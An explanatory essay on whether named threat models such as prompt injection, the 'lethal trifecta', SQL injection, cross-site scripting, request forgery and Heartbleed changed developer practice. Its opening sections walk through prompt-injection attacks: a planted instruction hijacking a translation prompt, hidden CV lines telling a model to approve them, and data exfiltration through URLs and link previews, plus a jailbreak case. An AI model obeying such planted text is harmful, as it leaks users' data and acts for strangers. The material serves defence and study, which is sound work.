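# How named threat models spread security practice among AI developers

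## What a named threat model is, and the attack behind the AI examples

A named threat model is a label for a way of attacking a computer system, short enough for people to remember, search for and apply as a test. Security engineers have used such labels for decades. Since 2022, developers whose products rely on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have adopted several new ones, including "prompt injection", the "lethal trifecta" and the "Rule of Two". These labels started in blog posts and forum threads and now appear in vendor documentation, technical standards and product settings. It is less clear whether they have changed what developers build or mostly how developers talk about security.

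### Threat models and their short names

Such a label stands for a full threat model, which is a statement of what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, and how. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the consortium that sets web standards, gives the example of a browser feature for confirming payments. A merchant might show a customer a charge of $10 and later claim that the customer approved $100. A threat model for the feature records that possibility, what the designers did about it, what they assumed about other people's software, and what risk remains.

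The W3C draft does not require an exhaustive list. *Threat Modeling Project*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is stricter and defines a threat model as a structured representation of all the information that affects an application's security. Under either definition, a threat model is an analysis of one particular system, so a label of two or three words does not qualify. Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* recommends creating several representations of a system because no single view is ideal. A name offers only one view, so how much it helps depends on whether it draws attention to where the danger lies in a given product.

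Security names refer to several kinds of things. A vulnerability class is a kind of flaw that recurs in many programs, such as SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written site runs them. A branded vulnerability is a single bug that its finders publish with a catchy name and often a logo, such as Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. A design rule limits what developers may build. Under the Chrome browser's Rule of 2, for example, a piece of code may combine at most two of three risks: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Installing a patch fixes a branded bug, but a vulnerability class comes back every time another developer makes the same mistake, so naming one has a slower effect, through changes in developers' habits and tools.

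Prompt injection is a vulnerability class. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The trifecta is a compressed threat model that people also apply as a design rule.

### Agents, tools and MCP

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it do other things, developers give it tools, which are software functions that search a mailbox, fetch a web page or run code. The model writes a request, the surrounding program (the "harness") runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as more text, which it uses to produce its next step. After years of avoiding the word "agent" and collecting 211 definitions of it on Twitter, Willison (2025) settled on one in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an agent "runs tools in a loop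 to achieve a goal".

Two features of that loop matter for security. First, anything a tool returns, including a stranger's email or web page, goes into the same text as the user's request. Second, the harness is ordinary code, so a developer can add a deterministic control to it, such as a network block that works no matter what the model writes.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. According to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025), two of the company's engineers designed it because every pairing of an AI application with an outside service needed custom code. Ten assistants and fifty services could require 500 connections. With a shared standard, each assistant needs one MCP client and each service one MCP server, 60 pieces of software in all. The server offers the tools and, according to the Model Context Protocol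 documentation, can run on the user's machine or remotely. Anthropic released the standard in November 2024. By July 2026, the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

The same convenience lets users combine servers from different sources in ways that no developer has reviewed. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) called this his biggest problem with MCP, because it leaves critical security decisions to end users.

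### Prompt injection, step by step

The simplest case involves no tools. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), the post that named the attack, describes a translation app built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. The developer writes a fixed instruction to translate the text that follows, and the user types a sentence. The app joins the two and sends them to the model as one string. If the user types a remark about a dog and some chickens, the model returns it in Spanish.

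Now suppose the user types a request to forget the translation and recite a poem in the voice of a pirate. The app joins this text to the developer's prompt as before, so the model receives one string with two instructions and nothing to mark which came from the app and which from the user. Quite often the model produces the pirate poem. A warning in the developer's part of the prompt doesn't reliably prevent this, because the warning is only more text in the same string. GPT-3 followed the planted instruction even after a long warning.

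Databases once had a very similar problem, and the solution is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note to his post calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation treats instructions and data differently.

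Today's products insert markers that label each passage as the developer's, the user's, the model's own or a tool's output, and model makers train their models to use information from tool output but not follow instructions in it. The labels are still part of a single stream of text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how far models rely on them. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role it was assigning to a passage. When they applied the classifiers to text whose style and label disagreed, the assigned role matched the style, so text that sounded like a user's message registered as one even under a tool's label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time where this role confusion was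 lowest and 70 per cent where it was highest.

That is a correlation, but the researchers also ran an experiment. In attacks on six OpenAI models from 2025, they reworded the planted text to keep its meaning but remove the style it was imitating, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Newer models may well resist more of these attempts, but Ye and colleagues suspect that current defences work largely by recognising attacks like those in training, which would leave a model exposed to an unfamiliar one.

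A user who gets a translation app to write a pirate poem has harmed nobody. The serious form is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party who never uses the system plants the text. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV instructing the model to approve it, and the recruiter sees only a good score. With an agent, the hidden line could also be in an email or a web page, and the agent could act on it.

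The line doesn't have to look suspicious either. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of an attack that outside researchers had reported to the company the year before. It reads like a dull workplace email about restructuring, with action items, so a filter that looks for telltale phrases has little to catch. The attack worked half the time in testing.

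### How data leaves through an address

Exfiltration means sending stolen data out of a system to an attacker. An agent can do this just by fetching a web page, even if it has no permission to send email or post messages. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can include extra text, and that the server usually logs every full address requested from it. If planted text gets an agent to put a private detail into an address on the attacker's server, and something then requests that address, the attacker can read the detail in the log.

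The request may not look like it is sending anything. When a chat window displays an image from the web, it sends a request to the image's address. Chat programs such as Slack and Discord fetch any link that appears in a conversation to show a title and a small picture. A chatbot can therefore leak data by posting a link, before anyone clicks it (Willison, 2024). The user may see a loading icon or nothing at all.

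In the notes to his 2025 talk, Willison listed fourteen products in which researchers had reported leaks of this general kind between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data leaked. These fixes did not make the models less likely to follow planted text.

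### Jailbreaking is something else

Jailbreaking means persuading a model to produce output that its maker trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for a weapon. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself, while prompt injection attacks an application and requires that someone combined trusted and untrusted text. The two overlap in some cases. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source, such as the developer's instructions.

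The distinction matters in practice because it affects whether developers think the problem is theirs. Willison observed that developers who take prompt injection to mean coaxing a chatbot into saying something awful often dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model maker. They may then ship an email assistant that a stranger can steer by sending an email. Jailbreaking can also have serious consequences. In June 2026, as Willison recorded at the time, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic had to disable both for all customers. Experts had asked Fable 5 to fix some faulty code after it refused to review the same code for security flaws, and no third party had planted instructions for the model.

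### Four grades of evidence

A name can travel a long way without changing any software. Evidence that it has spread practice comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. People use the term.
2. Documents cite it.
3. Developers build a feature on it.
4. Successful attacks become rarer.

It is tempting to treat each grade as a promise of the next, and each time there is a gap.

The popularity of a term is little evidence of what its users mean by it. In Willison's experience, people who hear a new term guess its meaning instead of looking it up, and those who had never heard of SQL injection guessed wrong about prompt injection. People who guess also write guidelines and training courses, and David C reports that many security professionals with a background in web applications misunderstand the attack. A document that contains the term may therefore only pass on the misunderstanding.

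A company can cite a named threat model in a paragraph without committing its engineers to anything. Even when it describes real safeguards under a well-known name, the safeguards may have come from elsewhere. OpenAI's post on resisting prompt injection uses the term throughout, but it explains ChatGPT's defences by comparing them with customer service staff whom callers try to deceive. It also explains them through source-sink analysis, an established engineering method that looks for a path from a place where an attacker can influence a system to a capability that can do damage.

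A feature's resemblance to a named threat model is weak evidence that the model influenced it, unless dates or a statement from the people who built the feature support the link. Willison (2023) reported that OpenAI began checking in December 2023 whether an image was safe before ChatGPT displayed it. The check blocks one of the data-theft routes that the lethal trifecta describes, but Willison did not publish the trifecta until June 2025.

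A security feature with a clear origin may still do little to reduce the number of successful attacks, because each feature covers a particular route. OpenAI's later safeguard lets an agent fetch an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already seen that exact address in public, since OpenAI reasons that such an address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. OpenAI says that this guards against leaks through the address itself and does not make the page at that address trustworthy. The security blog Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* raises the concern that not every developer at OpenAI might know about the safeguard and adopt it. Small oversights like this are enough to leave a route open. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, restricted its requests to approved domains, but a researcher found an address on one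 of them that forwarded requests elsewhere.

A decline in attacks would be the best evidence, but it is also the hardest to observe. OpenAI says that in the cases it is aware of, most attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but a company may never hear about a quiet leak. Benchmarks do not solve this problem because, as Ye and colleagues note, human testers routinely break models with near-perfect scores. A real decline could also have causes other than the name. SQL injection is now rare on websites, and David C credits a decade of breaches, which led to better defaults and approaches. Those defaults protect even programmers who have never heard the term.

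## Naming classes of software flaw, 1988 to 2013

The names that AI developers use are only a few years old, so any effect on attacks has had little time to show. Some older classes of software flaw have had names for more than twenty years, and for most of them someone has also counted how often the flaw turned up.

### The confused deputy

The oldest of these names comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer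 learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler was allowed to access the billing file even though the customer was not. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the customer and the company and could not indicate whose it was using for a given request. He considered having the compiler refuse every file in the system directory, but that could block legitimate writes. Checking only for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

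Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it. Hardy had heard of capabilities before the accident, so the fix is older than the name. His company built an operating system, KeyKOS, around them. He gave no figures on how common confused deputies were elsewhere, so his account cannot show whether they became less common after he named them. He did identify how the mistake arose. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission.

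### SQL injection

rain.forest.puppy (1998), in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, described what programmers now call SQL injection. The article appeared in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered* identifies the author as Jeff Forristal and credits him with the first public discussion of the flaw. Forristal didn't use the modern name. He wrote that people could "piggyback" commands onto a website's own. A colleague had reported the problem to Microsoft, whose answer, according to Forristal, was that it was not a problem.

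One of his examples was a web page that looks up a name from a phone number. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. In a simplified version, the programmer writes the beginning of a command, and the program adds whatever the visitor typed:

`"SELECT name FROM phonetable WHERE phone = " + input`

If the visitor types 5551212, the database receives this and returns a name:

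`SELECT name FROM phonetable WHERE phone = 5551212`

Now suppose the visitor types the number and then a second command. The database receives:

`SELECT name FROM phonetable WHERE phone = 5551212 SELECT * FROM table1`

The second command retrieves everything in a different table. Forristal's test database, Microsoft SQL Server 6.5, accepted several commands in a row, so it ran both. The database was working correctly, because it received valid SQL and nothing in the text showed that the programmer wrote the first command and a stranger wrote the second.

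A programmer can try to clean the input first. One of Microsoft's page formats did this by doubling each single quotation mark, so that a visitor couldn't close a piece of quoted text and start a command after it. But Forristal pointed out that numbers have no quotation marks around them, so the phone-number page was still open to attack. Cleaning can block some attacks, but programmers have to get it right for every kind of input in every query.

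With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT name FROM phonetable WHERE phone = ?`

The database parses this text as one command with one comparison. The program supplies the visitor's input separately, as the value for the gap. If the input contains a second SELECT, the database treats the whole input as a phone number and either rejects it or finds no match. The database never parses the input as SQL, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing different characters. This method therefore removes the flaw, whereas cleaning the input only removes some of the attacks. A parameter can stand for a value but not for the name of a table. One of Forristal's other examples was a sample page that took a table name from the visitor, and there the programmer has to check the name against a fixed list.

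Forristal's 1998 article already included this fix. After some advice on quotation marks, he recommended passing the visitor's input as parameters to procedures stored on the database server. The name took longer to settle. The February 2000 advisory *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) still used the phrase "SQL hacking". By October 2002 CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, was using the term "SQL injection" but filed such bugs under "metachar", a category for mishandled special characters (CVE, 2002). It is unclear who coined the name. MySQL, a popular free database, got prepared statements, its version of the parameterised query, in June 2004.

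### Cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting exploits web pages that repeat what a user typed. A search page that can't find "banana", for example, usually includes the word in its reply. If the search term is a script and the site has no safeguard against this, the script becomes part of the results page, and the visitor's browser runs it with all the permissions of that site. An attacker can send someone a link containing such a search term. When the victim clicks it, the script can read the site's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, and send them to the attacker.

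Web developers had encountered cross-site scripting before it had a name. Robertson (2005), a web security manager, remembered a form of it on forums from about 1996. According to Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!*, a small group of the company's engineers proposed six names on 16 January 2000, including "Fraudulent Scripting" and "URL Parameter Script Insertion", and agreed on "Cross-Site Scripting" the next day. Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting Security Exposure Executive Summary* (2000) announced cross-site scripting on 2 February as a new class of attack.

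Programmers already knew that they should check whatever a user types, and Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting*, a list of questions and answers, addresses the objection that the problem was nothing new. Microsoft replied that many sites ignored the rule, judging by an informal survey, and that the possible damage was much wider than people had understood. It hoped to "galvanize web sites" into fixing their code, which was the only remedy because no vendor could issue a patch. A server can't always identify what a browser will treat as script, a browser can't identify which script on a page came from an attacker, and only the site's own developer knows what belongs in each field.

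Ten years later Microsoft's engineers noted that the meaning of the name had widened. In 2000 it covered only script that a site reflects straight back to the visitor, but it had since come to include script that a site stores and shows to others. They hoped the flaw would be gone by 2020.

Web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites, provided an automatic fix for cross-site scripting. In its announcement of a new list of web risks, OWASP (2017) named Ruby on Rails 3, released in 2010, and React, released in 2013, as frameworks that resist this flaw. By default, both convert special characters in text so that a browser displays them instead of running them as code.

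### Cross-site request forgery

Cross-site scripting can steal a user's login cookies, whereas cross-site request forgery uses them while they stay in the user's browser. Browsers traditionally sent a site's cookies with every request to that site, even when a page on another site had triggered the request. In *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, a post to the Bugtraq security mailing list, Peter W (2001) gave the example of a page with an image whose address is an order to a share-trading site. If a victim who is logged in to the trading site opens the page, the browser tries to fetch the image and sends the order with the victim's cookies.

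The browser here is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it applies the user's authority to an address a stranger chose. Peter W did not mention Hardy's term, which was then thirteen years old. He coined a new one, abbreviated it CSRF, and suggested pronouncing it "sea surf".

He also described a fix, in which the site puts a random one-time code into its own form and refuses any request without it. An attacker can copy everything else in the request but can't guess the code. Developers were unlikely to learn this from their training. Peter W had attended courses on expensive, widely used frameworks, and the courses all seemed to teach the "easy way" of handling requests, which was vulnerable.

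The attack was older than its name. Weimer (2007), in *Announcement*, traced it to a technical standard on cookies from February 1997. Other names were also in use after 2001, and Burns (2005), in *Cross Site Reference Forgery*, listed "XSRF" and "Hostile Linking" among them. Shiflett (2005), in *Session Riding*, quoted a paper that proposed another name and complained that developers and security specialists had neglected the problem.

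In 2006, request forgery made up less than 0.1 per cent of the flaws reported to CVE, because few people were looking for it. Steven Christey, an engineer at MITRE, the nonprofit that runs CVE, told Dark Reading (*Beware of the Quiet Ones*) that professional auditors were finding the flaw but researchers who published bugs weren't searching for it. In 2008, Zeller and Felten's *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* reported a case on the New York Times website.

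Frameworks could supply the one-time code themselves. Ruby on Rails did so by default for new sites starting with version 2.0 in December 2007, and Django, another popular framework, followed in 2010.

### STRIDE and the OWASP Top Ten

Each of these names helps a developer who already suspects a particular flaw. Microsoft also needed a way to prompt developers who suspected nothing. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, an internal paper, offered the mnemonic STRIDE for six kinds of threat:

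- Spoofing, or posing as another user
- Tampering with data
- Repudiation, where someone can deny an action because there is no proof
- Information disclosure
- Denial of service
- Elevation of privilege, where a user gains powers that he or she should not have

Shostack writes in *20 Years of STRIDE* that the paper remained internal for more than a decade, and he considers it the first to structure the search for threats. The method spread inside Microsoft through company rules. Michael Howard, who co-wrote the company's book on secure programming, wrote in CODE Magazine that Microsoft did not consider a product's design complete without a threat model.

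In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack described how the method worked by 2008, when he was in charge of it. Engineers draw a diagram of a program's processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, and mark the places where privileges change. For each element, they then ask about the STRIDE threats that tend to affect that kind of element. If a data store holds logs, for example, they ask about repudiation, because an attacker might delete the evidence. A typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements.

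This procedure replaced brainstorming, which Shostack thought might work for experts. Most people doing the work were not, and he estimated they had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years. The advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many of them. To help security experts see the difficulty, he suggested they try thinking like a professional chef.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes that STRIDE's categories overlap, since an attacker who gains extra privileges can also tamper with data. The classification is still attractive because each category comes with a set of possible remedies. Shostack claimed only that the method was useful, and he listed measuring threat models as an open research problem. The main evidence that STRIDE prevented flaws is therefore Microsoft's own experience.

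OWASP's Top Ten was for people outside any one company. Williams (2003), in *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, announced the first edition on 13 January 2003. Christey, then editor of CVE, predicted in the announcement that customers would use it to ask vendors for a minimum standard of security. Something like that happened. According to OWASP, the standards and bodies that referred to the list by 2013 included PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security rules, and the US Federal Trade Commission. SecurityWeek reported that public bodies had used it as a test for accepting software under contract. A developer who had never read the list could therefore still have to satisfy it. (OWASP has since published a similar list for language models.)

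The Top Ten always relied on more than counts of the most common flaws. The OWASP project lead who announced the 2017 edition recalled adding request forgery in 2007 as a "forward looking item", without any data. He estimated that about 100 per cent of applications were vulnerable at the time. By 2017 the share was under 5 per cent, and OWASP dropped the flaw from the list.

### How common the flaws are now

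David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, but he gives no figures for either claim. A good measure would be the share of sites with at least one such flaw. Totals can mislead because one site may have a hundred flaws of one kind while another has none, as WhiteHat Security's *Website Security Statistics Report* (2007) explains.

WhiteHat, which scanned websites for paying customers, found SQL injection on 11 per cent of sites in 2011 and 7 per cent in 2012, according to IT World Canada. By 2014 its figure was about 6 per cent. Mike Sutton found 11.3 per cent of 1,000 websites vulnerable in 2006, according to Freitag's *Web Application Vulnerabilities trump Buffer Overflows*. His sample and WhiteHat's are too different to form one series. Neuhaus and Zimmermann, in *Security Trend Analysis with CVE Topic Models*, studied reports up to the end of 2009 and found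 SQL injection still rising.

A peak around 2010 fits these numbers. "Rare" is harder to confirm, because 6 per cent of websites is still a large number and the WhiteHat figures stop in 2014. Scanners that read source code instead of probing a running site found a fairly steady rate over the same years, so some of the apparent decline may come from defences placed in front of faulty code.

For software products, the evidence suggests the opposite. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a ranking built from CVE records, puts cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second and request forgery third. SQL injection rose one place from the year before. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), SQL injection records increased by almost 1,000 and cross-site scripting records by more than 3,000.

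The number of records can rise without code getting worse. MITRE points out that CVE as a whole is growing, which raised the counts for most kinds of flaw, and that the organisations assigning the categories have changed how they do it. Each record also counts once, however many sites run the faulty program. Few of these flaws appear on the US government's list of those that attackers have used. In the 2025 ranking, the figures were seven for cross-site scripting, four for SQL injection and none for request forgery, compared with twenty for a flaw that lets attackers run operating-system commands.

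David C's claim and MITRE's ranking can both be right, because a flaw can become rare on individual websites while it persists in the products that organisations buy. In March 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert that describes SQL injection as a persistent defect in commercial software. They issued it in response to attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, which came more than 24 years after Forristal described the flaw and its fix. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites an estimate that the attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people.

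### Knowing the name, or having the default

Set side by side, the dates show long gaps between the name of a flaw and an automatic fix.

| Flaw | First described | Named | Fix available | Fix on by default | How common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | 1988, from an event around 1977 | 1988 | Before the event | In capability systems such as KeyKOS | No counts |
| Cross-site scripting | Remembered from about 1996 | January 2000 | February 2000 | Rails 3 in 2010, React in 2013 | 53% of scanned sites in 2012; first in MITRE's 2025 ranking |
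| SQL injection | December 1998 | By October 2002 | December 1998; in MySQL from 2004 | No single date | 11% of scanned sites in 2011, 7% in 2012; second in 2025 |
| Request forgery | February 1997 | June 2001 | June 2001 | Rails 2.0 in 2007, Django in 2010 | About 100% of applications in 2007 (an estimate), under 5% in 2017; third in 2025 |

Knowing the name "request forgery" does not seem to have been enough for developers to prevent the flaw. In 2007, six years after it was named, nearly every application still had it, if the OWASP project lead's estimate is roughly right. The large fall came after frameworks began to add the one-time code. The project lead wrote that anyone using a modern framework was "pretty much covered without doing anything". Willison (2018) concluded that "defaults really do matter" when he learned that the flaw had left the list.

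The project lead also called the decline a success for the Top Ten, and he has a point, because the people who write frameworks have to learn about a flaw before they can protect anyone from it. The Rails command that turns on the protection is `protect_from_forgery`, and Django's component has "Csrf" in its name. This shows that the people who built these features knew the flaw's name, though it doesn't prove that the name caused them to build the features.

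Cross-site scripting had at least as much publicity as SQL injection. By 2002 CVE had a separate category for it but not for SQL injection, and it was on the first OWASP Top Ten. It was still present on more than half the sites that WhiteHat scanned in 2012. Microsoft (2025) reports that its security team dealt with over 970 cases between January 2024 and mid-2025.

The kind of fix probably explains the difference. A framework produces a site's forms and receives the replies, so it can insert a code and check it without the developer having to decide anything. Microsoft explained in 2000 that safe handling of text depends on where the text will appear and what the developer wants it to do. SQL injection is somewhere in between. A database library can offer parameters, but a programmer who joins strings together instead still gets a working query, and may get no warning.

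There is some evidence for the other explanation, that developers learned. In the early years, many didn't know about SQL injection. Litchfield, in *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, blamed a lack of understanding or even "complete ignorance" of the problem. Among WhiteHat's customers, the average number of serious flaws per site fell from 1,111 in 2007 to 79 in 2011, according to SecurityWeek. No single default can account for a drop that large. Greater awareness might, although these companies paid someone to find their flaws, so they may have improved faster than others.

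Defaults also fail when developers switch them off or work around them. After OWASP dropped request forgery in 2017, Ryan Barnett of the internet company Akamai objected in Dark Reading's *New OWASP Top 10 List Includes Three New Web Vulns* that many developers did not use the protections in their frameworks, or applied them incorrectly. He added that a cross-site scripting flaw can defeat the protection against request forgery. CISA and the FBI seem to have had the same weakness in mind for SQL injection in 2024, when they asked manufacturers for libraries that make parameterised queries the default and for checks on each code change before it goes into the product.

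## Bugs with brand names and a browser's design rule, 2014 to 2021

A single bug, unlike a whole class of flaws, can be fixed with one patch, but everyone who runs the program has to install it. In 2014 a security company gave a bug a name, a logo and a website so that people would install the patch quickly. Other researchers copied the idea, and security specialists still disagree about whether it helps.

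### Heartbleed

The bug was in OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their traffic. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, explains how it worked. Either side of an encrypted connection can send the other a short "heartbeat" message and state its length, and the other side returns the same text to show that it is still there. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. If a visitor sent one byte but said it was 64 kilobytes, the server returned that byte and whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords or the private key the site uses to prove its identity. OpenSSL kept no log of heartbeats, so a site's owner could not tell whether anyone had taken anything.

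Neel Mehta of Google found the Heartbleed bug on 21 March 2014, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. Blue (2014) reports in *The branded bug* that Ossi Herrala, a system administrator at Codenomicon, thought of the name because the heartbeat code was bleeding information out of memory. Leena Snidate, a designer there, drew the logo in a few hours. The bug's website went live on 7 April, the day the OpenSSL project released its patch. Codenomicon's chief research officer told Blue that the purpose was to spread the news and get people to fix their systems as soon as possible.

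Pew Research Center's *Main Findings* (2014) reports a survey of 1,501 American adults, conducted between 23 and 27 April. Among internet users, 64 per cent had heard of Heartbleed, and 39 per cent had changed a password or closed an account because of it (61 per cent of those who had heard of it). That is a large response to a bug in an encryption library, though only 19 per cent of adults had heard "a lot" about it, compared with 46 per cent for the tensions between Russia and Ukraine. The survey cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the news coverage or the seriousness of the bug. Users also could not repair a server by changing their passwords; the people who ran the sites had to do that.

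### How many sites completed the repair

Administrators had to take three steps. The first was to install the patch, which stopped the leak. Because an attacker might already have copied the private key, they also needed a new key and a new certificate, the signed file browsers use to check which key belongs to a site. Finally, they had to have the old certificate revoked. Otherwise, anyone who had copied the old key could impersonate the site until that certificate expired.

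The most quoted repair figures come from a University of Maryland news release, UMIACS's *Levin, Dumitras Investigating Fixes for Heartbleed Bug*. It reports that about 93 per cent of the websites examined had patched correctly within three weeks, but only 13 per cent had followed up with the other measures. The underlying study, *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, used scans of servers belonging to the million most popular sites. For replacement and revocation, it counted certificates instead of sites. Of 107,712 certificates whose keys Heartbleed could have exposed, owners had replaced 27 per cent after three weeks and revoked about 13 per cent, so the release's 13 per cent seems to be the share of certificates revoked. The paper reports that around 10 per cent of vulnerable sites had not fixed the bug, while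 the team's conference slides put the share still vulnerable at about 6 per cent.

Other counts look much worse, mostly because they start later or include different machines.

| Source | What it counted | Patched | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMIACS | Popular websites, after three weeks | About 93% | 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Vulnerable popular sites and their certificates, after three weeks | About 90% of sites | 27% of certificates replaced, about 13% revoked |
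| Durumeric and colleagues | Popular sites still vulnerable after two days, followed for a month | 73% | 10% replaced certificates |
| Cobb, for IBM | "Affected servers", after two months | Just over half | Not given |

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning two days after the announcement, by which time all of the 100 most popular sites had patched. They estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of the encrypted sites in the top million were vulnerable at first, and found 11.5 per cent vulnerable on 9 April and 3.1 per cent on 4 June. By June, then, between 87 and 94 per cent of the sites vulnerable on the first day had patched, as had 73 per cent of those still vulnerable on 9 April. The two teams' results broadly agree when measured from the same starting point.

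The lowest figure is from Cobb (2015), a post on IBM's security blog that does not explain how the servers were counted. Counting every machine on the internet, instead of popular websites, would produce a lower number. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the whole public internet on 24 April and found 588,686 vulnerable machines, 56 per cent of them embedded devices. Printers, firewalls and security cameras all used OpenSSL, and the owners of many such devices probably could not patch them at the time.

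All the studies that looked beyond patching found that far fewer owners dealt with their certificates than patched. Some who got a new certificate gained nothing because they kept the old private key, which an attacker might have stolen. Among the late patchers that Durumeric and colleagues followed, 14 per cent of those who got a new certificate did this.

One explanation is that administrators did not understand the problem. Dumitraș (2014), who worked on the Zhang study, thought many did not see why they had to revoke an old certificate after getting a new one. Fortune (2015) quotes a more charitable view, that some organisations had weighed the cost and accepted the risk. Revocation could be much more expensive than patching. The internet company CloudFlare put the cost of the extra traffic from revoking its customers' certificates at about $400,000 a month. The two explanations probably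 apply to different owners, but weighing costs does not easily explain why an owner would keep a key that might have been stolen.

The name "Heartbleed" suggests that something is leaking, which is a good reason to install a patch. But it doesn't convey that an attacker may still have a stolen private key after the leak is patched.

### Whether the name sped up repairs

The closest comparison is with a bug found in 2008, when researchers discovered that Debian, a version of Linux, had been generating OpenSSL keys that an attacker could guess. Durumeric and colleagues found that owners fixed Heartbleed somewhat faster, and thought publicity had helped, although they could not identify the exact cause. But they counted a Debian server as fixed only when it had a new key, and a Heartbleed server as soon as it was patched. When they counted new certificates instead, the owners of Heartbleed servers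 were slower. Durumeric's team suspected this was because the Debian keys were certainly weak, while Heartbleed only might have exposed a site's key.

In an experiment three weeks after the announcement, they collected the contact addresses for about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable, excluding embedded devices. They emailed a random half of the contacts a list of their vulnerable machines. Eight days later, 39.5 per cent of these contacts had begun patching, compared with 26.8 per cent of those who had not yet received an email, a relative increase of 47 per cent.

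Seventeen of the operators who replied also filled in a short survey, and all of them already knew about Heartbleed. Their machines were still vulnerable most often because the operator did not control them or an earlier check had missed them. More publicity would not have helped these operators find the machines they had overlooked. The bug's fame may still have made them more willing to act, and Durumeric and colleagues asked whether so many would have responded without it.

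In a review of the flaws of 2020, Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux, argued that branding a flaw does not help anyone fix it faster. It considered only two of that year's branded flaws serious enough to need extra explanation for customers. Within a week, the company released patches for 89 per cent of the flaws it rated critical, and within a month it had released patches for all of them. These figures are good, but Red Hat did not separate branded flaws from the rest. They also measure how fast a vendor released patches, whereas Heartbleed's problem was with the people who had to install them.

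Cobb argued that knowing the name Heartbleed had not raised the patch rate, and compared it with an unbranded flaw in Apache Cordova, a toolkit for building phone apps. Three months after the Cordova patch came out, 59 per cent of banking apps still lacked it, and Cobb called the Heartbleed figure only slightly different. But updating a library on a server is a different job from releasing a new version of a banking app, so the similar figures are weak evidence about whether names affect patching.

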